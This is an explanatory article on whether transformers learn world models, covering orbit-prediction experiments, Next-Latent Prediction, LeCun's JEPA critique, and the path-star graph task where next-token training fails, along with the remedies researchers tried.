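The probe result is weaker evidence that the model predicts orbits by computing forces. The probe's average error was still about 25 per cent, and a model that only fits ellipses could contain enough information about speed and distance for a probe to estimate the force. To tell whether the model computes forces or only fits ellipses, researchers need to know what else it represents.

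### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for both methods in transformers trained on simpler orbits around a fixed sun. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. If the time Δt between observations is short, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third adds the effect of a, the acceleration due to gravity. For example, suppose an orbit is circular with radius 1, in units where the acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the horizontal coordinate has gone from 1 to 0.980, a straight line would take it to 0.960. The third term subtracts 0.039, which gives the correct value of 0.921.

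Kepler's method fits an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continues along it. When Liu and colleagues gave a transformer 100 positions, linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions in the context, the probes recovered the forces (about 0.999) better than the shape.

The transformer with the longer context made better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. In this experiment, the model with the lower loss used Kepler's method. The researchers got a model to use Newton's method only by withholding information that would have improved its predictions.

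Liu and colleagues also blame the way the original experiment turned positions into tokens. Before training, a transformer's vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than its vectors for two random words. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates explained only 86 per cent of the variation. An inaccurate representation of position makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Using coordinates as numbers avoided this problem, but the transformer still learned ellipses when its context was long.

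These experiments also relied on probes and did not edit the activations to check whether the model used the information the probes detected. If it did, even the Kepler version would have a world model by the definition used for Othello, because it would represent the shape of the orbit and use it to predict. It would still lack the more general law that explains the shape.

### What the training data leaves open

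For a planet orbiting a sun alone, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same positions, so we can't tell from low loss on such orbits which one a model has learned. A set of separate rules for different kinds of orbit could predict just as well, if it covered all the orbits in the data. The predictions differ when two planets pass close enough to pull each other off course, because Newton's law accounts for that pull and a fixed ellipse doesn't. Vafa and colleagues left such interactions out of their simulations because they are usually tiny.

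Large language models may be more likely to learn the law of gravity than a model trained only on orbits. Their training text also covers tides, rockets and falling objects, and one law that helps with all of these might be easier to learn than separate rules for each. Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two taxi models offers some support. The models were the same size, but one was trained on random routes and the other on slightly varied shortest routes. The researchers could reliably identify 99.6 per cent of intersections in the first model but only 17.1 per cent in the second.

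Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers described a planet orbiting a sun and listed 450 of its positions, giving the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other values without being told that the numbers were forces. Within one system the masses don't change, so the force equals a constant divided by r², where r is the distance between the planet and the sun, and a single known value is enough to find the constant. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

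All three models were trained on text about Newton's law, so such training doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise when to use the law. But the test covered only five solar systems, and each model had to write out hundreds of numbers in one reply. The results provide little evidence about newer models, or about what these three would have done if the prompt had mentioned force.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

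Instead of changing the data, researchers can change the training task. A transformer can always look back at earlier tokens, so it has no need to condense them into one compact summary. *Next-Latent Prediction*, or NextLat, adds a reason to do so. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small second network alongside the transformer. It receives the transformer's final activations at one token, together with the token that comes next, and has to predict the transformer's final activations at that next token. The full loss is

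L = L(next token) + λ₁ L(next state) + λ₂ L(agreement)

The second term measures the error in the predicted activations. The third measures how much the token probabilities computed from the predicted activations differ from those computed from the real ones. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each of these terms counts. During training, the real activations are a fixed target, because otherwise the transformer could make them easy to predict by producing nearly the same activations everywhere.

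Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model gets both the next token and the next state exactly right, its activations at each token must form a belief state, meaning that they contain everything in the past that matters for the future. This is because the current state determines the probabilities of the next token. The state and that token together determine the next state, which determines the probabilities of the token after it, and so on to the end of the text.

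They tested the method on the Manhattan taxi routes and compared it with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead.

| Training | Valid routes | Valid routes with forced detours | Consistency score | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160 |
| Multiple tokens | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 58 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 53 |

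The consistency score measures how often the model continues the same way after two different routes to the same intersection. NextLat did better than ordinary training in every column, but multi-token prediction did equally well on detours and nearly as well on two other measures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from predicting further ahead. In a separate comparison of smaller models, Beckmann and colleagues found that NextLat raised the score for how well a model represented the connections between intersections from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, but raised success on a harsher detour test only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

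NextLat also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Predicting one state ahead raised accuracy from 33.1 to 54.8 per cent. Predicting eight steps ahead, NextLat reached 58.7 per cent and multi-token prediction 57.3 per cent.

The gains on ordinary language were much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The better version of NextLat raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent, but its loss on the web text was about 0.03 higher. Its clearest advantage was speed, because the second network could draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once. This made text generation up to 3.3 times as fast.

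Teoh and colleagues did not try NextLat on orbits, and it might not lead a model to learn Newton's law from them. The shape of an ellipse, the planet's place on it and the time it takes to complete an orbit are enough to predict every later position, so a compact belief state can leave out forces.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the training data. In a 2022 position paper, he argued that token prediction can't produce the structured representations a system needs to reason and plan. Before he left Meta, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer).

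LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model turns an observation, such as a video frame, into an abstract representation and predicts the representation of what comes next. In a video of a road, the representation could leave out how each leaf on a tree moves and keep whether the car ahead is braking. In the full version, the prediction also depends on what the system does, so the system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

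Some evidence supports this approach. According to Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had not seen before. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that predicting representations was more robust than predicting raw input when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. In their theory, a larger representation leaves out less of the world but needs more data to learn.

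The orbit experiment supports LeCun's view that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. But it doesn't show that JEPA would do better. A list of planetary positions has little irrelevant detail to discard, and an ellipse is already an abstract representation that predicts well.

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) answers that language models are a special case of world models. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is choosing a token, and the rule is to add that token to the text. Dubois argues that LeCun confuses the tokens a model reads and writes with what it represents internally, and cites the Othello board as an example.

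The formal part of this argument proves very little about physics. A table of word frequencies fits the same definition, because the rule is trivial: add a word to the text. That rule has nothing to do with how planets move. The Othello evidence is a stronger reply, but Dubois doesn't discuss the orbit experiment, which had a much less favourable result.

Dubois also describes methods between the two positions. Multi-token prediction and NextLat move part of the way from predicting tokens to predicting states, and both can still train on ordinary text. The full version of JEPA needs records of what a system observed, what it did and what happened next. Dubois estimates that about a billion such examples exist, compared with 10 trillion tokens of text on the internet. He agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan with a model of how actions change the world.

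The dispute remains open in 2026. LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build general world models that predict the effects of actions. According to an article in Transformer, planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Language models have kept improving as developers have made them larger, and the article reports little hard evidence that this will stop soon.

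## A path-finding task that next-token training fails to teach

The orbit model predicted accurately without learning the law of gravity. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where next-token training doesn't produce even accurate predictions. The model has to find a path through a small network of numbered points, called nodes. A person can learn the method in a minute, but after 200,000 examples the model does no better than guessing.

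In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length start from one central node and never meet. The prompt lists every link between neighbouring nodes in random order, then names the central node and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. An example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, has three arms that start from node 4:

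- 4, 8, 2, 7
- 4, 9, 1, 3
- 4, 5, 10, 6

The model reads the arms as a shuffled list of pairs, such as "8 2, 4 5, 1 3, 10 6, 4 8, 9 1, 2 7, 4 9, 5 10", followed by the start, 4, and the end, 7. It should then write "4 8 2 7". The easy way to solve this is to work backwards. Only "2 7" ends in 7, and only "8 2" ends in 2. The pair "4 8" then leads back to the start. The numbers and the order of the pairs change in every example, so the model has to learn the method instead of memorising answers.

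### One hard token among easy ones

With teacher forcing, the model always receives the true path up to the node it has to predict. This makes most of the path easy to predict.

| Node to predict | Path so far | Simplest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | nothing | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 8 | 4 | Three pairs begin with 4, so work backwards from 7 |
| 2 | 4 8 | Find the pair that begins with 8 |
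| 7 | 4 8 2 | Find the pair that begins with 2 |

The model can find the last two nodes just by looking them up in the list of pairs. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

A model that uses the shortcut and guesses between the three arms has a loss of log 3, or 1.10, at node 8 and almost none elsewhere. An ideal predictor would have no loss at any node, so the training task does reward the right method, but gradient descent may not find it. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes provide almost no further training signal. Only the loss at node 8 remains, and to remove it the model has to carry out the whole backward search within a single prediction.

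Getting part of that search right doesn't help. Suppose each arm has five nodes, so the model has to take three steps back from the end, and it could use any of ten operations at each step. Only one of the 1,000 possible combinations reliably finds the right node. A combination with two correct steps and one wrong one still leads to the wrong place, so its loss is no better than if all three were wrong. With 20 nodes per arm, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan present this as an informal argument, and they note that a model that tended to repeat the same operation at every step would have only ten options to try.

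### Testing both halves of the explanation

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent architecture instead of attention. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large on new graphs of the same size as those in training.

| Arms, nodes per arm | Guessing | Whole path, next-token training | First step only | Path written backwards | "Teacherless" training |
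|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With next-token training, accuracy was about the same as guessing an arm. To check that the model was using the shortcut, the researchers gave it a randomly chosen first step and let it continue. GPT-2 Large had learned to follow links and ignore the destination. On graphs with up to ten arms, it followed the chosen arm to its end at least 99.7 per cent of the time, whether or not the prompt named that end.

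To test why the model never learned the hard token, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the easy tokens, which make up the rest of the path, from the training text. The model still did no better than guessing, as the "first step only" column shows. It therefore fails because the first step is too hard to learn on its own, not because the easy tokens interfere. The later nodes could have helped the model learn that step, but the shortcut prevents this.

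Two changes to the training helped the model learn the task. When GPT-2 Large had to write the path backwards, from 7 to 4, it could find each node with a single lookup, and it learned the task almost perfectly. In teacherless training, the researchers replaced the true path in the model's input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. It learned the nodes near the end of the path first. Finding the node before 7 takes only one step back, and each earlier node takes one more.

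Teacherless training provides good evidence for the explanation, but it is not a reliable remedy. It failed completely on the graphs with 20 arms or 20 nodes per arm. It worked for the small transformer only on the easiest graph, and it didn't work for Mamba on any graph.

### Errors that accumulate

Critics of next-token prediction, including LeCun, often make a different complaint, that errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. If the model has a probability ε of making an error at each token, the probability that it writes n tokens without one is

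P(no errors) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that gets 1 per cent of tokens wrong has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. This calculation assumes that the model has already learned to predict each token well, and it does not account for whether an error can be repaired. A program that checks the output could detect the error, go back and try again.

The path-star failure happens at the first real decision, before errors can accumulate. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave their small transformer the correct first step, it completed arms of up to 40 nodes with hardly any errors, but training had never taught it how to choose an arm.

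They conclude that no program added afterwards could get a plan out of such a model. That is too strong for this task, because a program could check whether the path ends at the right node and, if not, have the model generate another. With five arms, ten random attempts would include the right path 89 per cent of the time. But this trial and error quickly becomes impractical. If a task required ten such choices in a row, random attempts would succeed about once in ten million.

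### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Frydenlund repeated the original experiment in 2024 with graphs of two to five arms, training 11 small transformers for each number of arms. All 44 failed, but all succeeded when they had to write the path backwards. Frydenlund then looked for other causes of the failure.

The order of the links was one factor. When the prompt kept each arm's links together and in order, and put the question before the list, every transformer learned the task with ordinary teacher forcing. This doesn't show that they learned to search, because the first step is then always the same distance before the end of the arm, and a model can find it by counting back.

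Another cause was overfitting. With 100 possible node numbers and two arms of five nodes, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ different problems, but the training data had only two million. A model would almost never see the same graph twice with a different end named in the prompt, so it could fit its training examples using accidental patterns unrelated to that end. Frydenlund added copies of each graph in which the prompt named the end of a different arm. This reduced overfitting, but the standard language-model design still failed on shuffled links.

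Other designs had some success. In an encoder-decoder model, each position in the prompt can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones. Three of 11 such models learned the task for three arms with one extra copy of each graph, and five did with two extra copies, though they still used teacher forcing to predict the path. A larger encoder-only model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, succeeded in nearly every run. Frydenlund also proved that the standard design can solve the task if its parameters have the right values, so the obstacle is learning those values.

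*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that the standard design can learn the task on small graphs. Generating new graphs throughout training wasn't enough, but the models could succeed if the prompt sometimes named a node partway along the arm instead of its end. In the example above, a prompt that names 8 reveals the first step, one that names 2 requires one step back, and one that names 7 requires two. The model can learn the short searches first and build on them to learn longer ones.

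Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding part of the true path during training. Models trained on branching trees succeeded on ordinary path-star graphs too. Frydenlund thinks all these changes help because they break the long search into parts that a model can learn separately. Some of the changes leave the copying shortcut available, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure.

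The difficulty seems to be following several links within one prediction, since models also usually fail when they have no arm left to choose. Frydenlund had models write out the first and last nodes of every arm before the path. The models learned which nodes belonged in the list and put them in order, but couldn't match each first node with the right last node, even when they had already written one of the pair and so had no arm to choose. Only four of 80 runs solved the task. Frydenlund questions whether following links within one prediction should count as planning.

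These results refute the claim that a standard model can't learn the task through teacher forcing, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary training teaches it well. None of the methods scaled well to graphs with more or longer arms, and success depended on details of the setup. When Frydenlund returned to the original data format, naming nodes partway along the arm worked in only three of 20 runs. Frydenlund's models were also very small, so the experiments don't show how much better a larger model would do.

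### A graph that the model has memorised

In all these experiments, each prompt describes a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead used one large graph throughout training. The model learned the graph's links as separate facts, much as the models in the biography experiments learned people's birthdays. The prompt then contained only the end of an arm, and the model had to write the path to it from the centre. They tested the model on arms whose individual links it had seen, but never the whole path.

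Next-token training now succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. It worked even when the researchers trained the model to predict only the first step, which had been too hard before. In the best cases, both a transformer and Mamba predicted the first step on unseen arms with 100 per cent accuracy, though some were ten links long.

The vectors that a model learns for its tokens explain this result. As the model memorised the links, its vectors for nodes on the same arm became similar. To find the first step, it only had to pick the neighbour of the central node whose vector was most like the end node's. This single comparison replaced a search through up to ten links. In a smaller test, models failed to learn such searches when the researchers kept the vectors from changing.

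The vectors became organised in this way even when the model trained only on individual links, not paths. The researchers argue that the usual explanations, such as a shortage of parameters, don't account for this. Models can also memorise the links as an unorganised list, and in small experiments they learned to do this first.

The failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found therefore depends on whether the model can organise the information in its parameters beforehand, which it can't do for a graph that appears only in the prompt. The failure is not a general limit on learning a distant consequence from one token. Even when the model stored the graph in its parameters, the large graphs required training on each link in both directions, because of the reversal curse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that clear evidence for this kind of reasoning comes only from symbolic tasks, and that results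 on ordinary language are mixed.

### Giving the model more of the future

If later tokens can teach a model how to choose an earlier one, one remedy is to train it to predict several tokens at once. In multi-token prediction, a model at node 4 has to predict 8, 2 and 7 together. It can't find 2 by looking up the link from 8, because 8 isn't in its input yet, but it can find 2 by taking one step back from 7. That step is part of the search it needs to find 8. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) develops a theory of why models learn the backward method from this kind of training but not from next-token prediction.

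Multi-token prediction does not always fix this failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several training tasks on graphs with up to five arms. On the hardest graph, two versions of multi-token prediction failed even with four prediction heads, each of which predicts a different future token. The only method with perfect accuracy trained the model to rank tokens by how soon they would appear. Frydenlund likewise found that ranking future tokens worked better than predicting them as an unordered set.

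Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next token. Teoh and colleagues, who developed Next-Latent Prediction, found that several methods for predicting extra tokens clearly had this effect.

Another approach keeps the training task and changes the text. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, inserted a short note just before the point where the model has to decide. The note contains tokens from later in the text. In the example above, the path might become "4, [note: 2], 8, 2, 7". To write the note, the model takes one step back from 7, and to write 8, it takes one step back from 2. They mixed these altered texts with normal ones and trained pretrained models on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.

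| Arms, nodes per arm | Ordinary text | With notes in training, none in use | With notes in training, model writes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 arms, 10 nodes | 50% | 50% | 91% |

The figures are for notes that contained a randomly chosen stretch of the path. After training with notes, the models could find the path on short arms without writing a note first, but on longer arms they had to write one. The notes also helped with an algorithm that finds groups of connected nodes in a graph, raising accuracy on the largest problems from 27 to 48 per cent. But the researchers chose where to put the notes in the path-star task because they knew which token was hard, and ordinary text doesn't come with its difficult decisions marked.

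Diffusion language models start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. They don't have to work from left to right, so they can begin at the end of the path. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for several such models on graphs with five arms. In some training runs, however, the model didn't learn the backward order early enough and ended up guessing forwards like a standard model.

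Developers have also used multi-token prediction in large language models. Thankaraj and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gloeckle and colleagues and by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These developers may not have been trying to improve planning, since predicting several tokens at once can also speed up text generation. The teacherless method came from researchers who wanted that speed, and Bachmann and Nagarajan adopted it to test their explanation.

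### From path-star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story writing. They imagine a plot in which Bob turns against his friend Alex, then later reveals that he was a double agent and lost their fight on purpose. A writer would have to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. But a model in training sees the betrayal before it has to predict the revelation, which makes the revelation easier to predict, so the model may never learn to plan one. They did not test this idea.

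Rhyming verse shows that language models can sometimes prepare for a later word. But finding a rhyme for "grab it" takes far fewer hidden steps than planning a plot, so the verse experiments don't settle the question about stories. Three-digit addition is a closer test, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, and fewer still when it wrote the answer backwards. It could still learn to write the answer in the usual order, but more slowly.

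The path-star task combines conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary text. Every example requires a search of the same length, the links have no meaning that could guide the search, and the data never shows the intermediate steps. A large collection of text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, as well as worked solutions. Frydenlund's experiments suggest that such variety should help, and Frydenlund expects the failure to matter much less for complex tasks. That is plausible, but a skill that appears in text only in its hardest form could still be difficult to learn. GPT-2 Large's earlier training on ordinary text didn't help it learn the path-star task through next-token training.

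Writing out the reasoning changes the problem more than variety does. A model that wrote "7, 2, 8, 4" before its answer would replace one hard prediction with several single lookups, which models learn easily, as the experiments with reversed paths show. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing out these steps if the model already sometimes works backwards. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests how well models can plan without writing anything down, so it avoided reinforcement learning, which usually lets models put their reasoning into words.

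Reinforcement learning would probably not help much if the model had to answer immediately. The model would get rewards often enough, since a guess among five arms is right one time in five, but each reward would only show that it had picked the right first step. GPT-2 Large got that information for every training example in the "first step only" experiment and still didn't learn to search.
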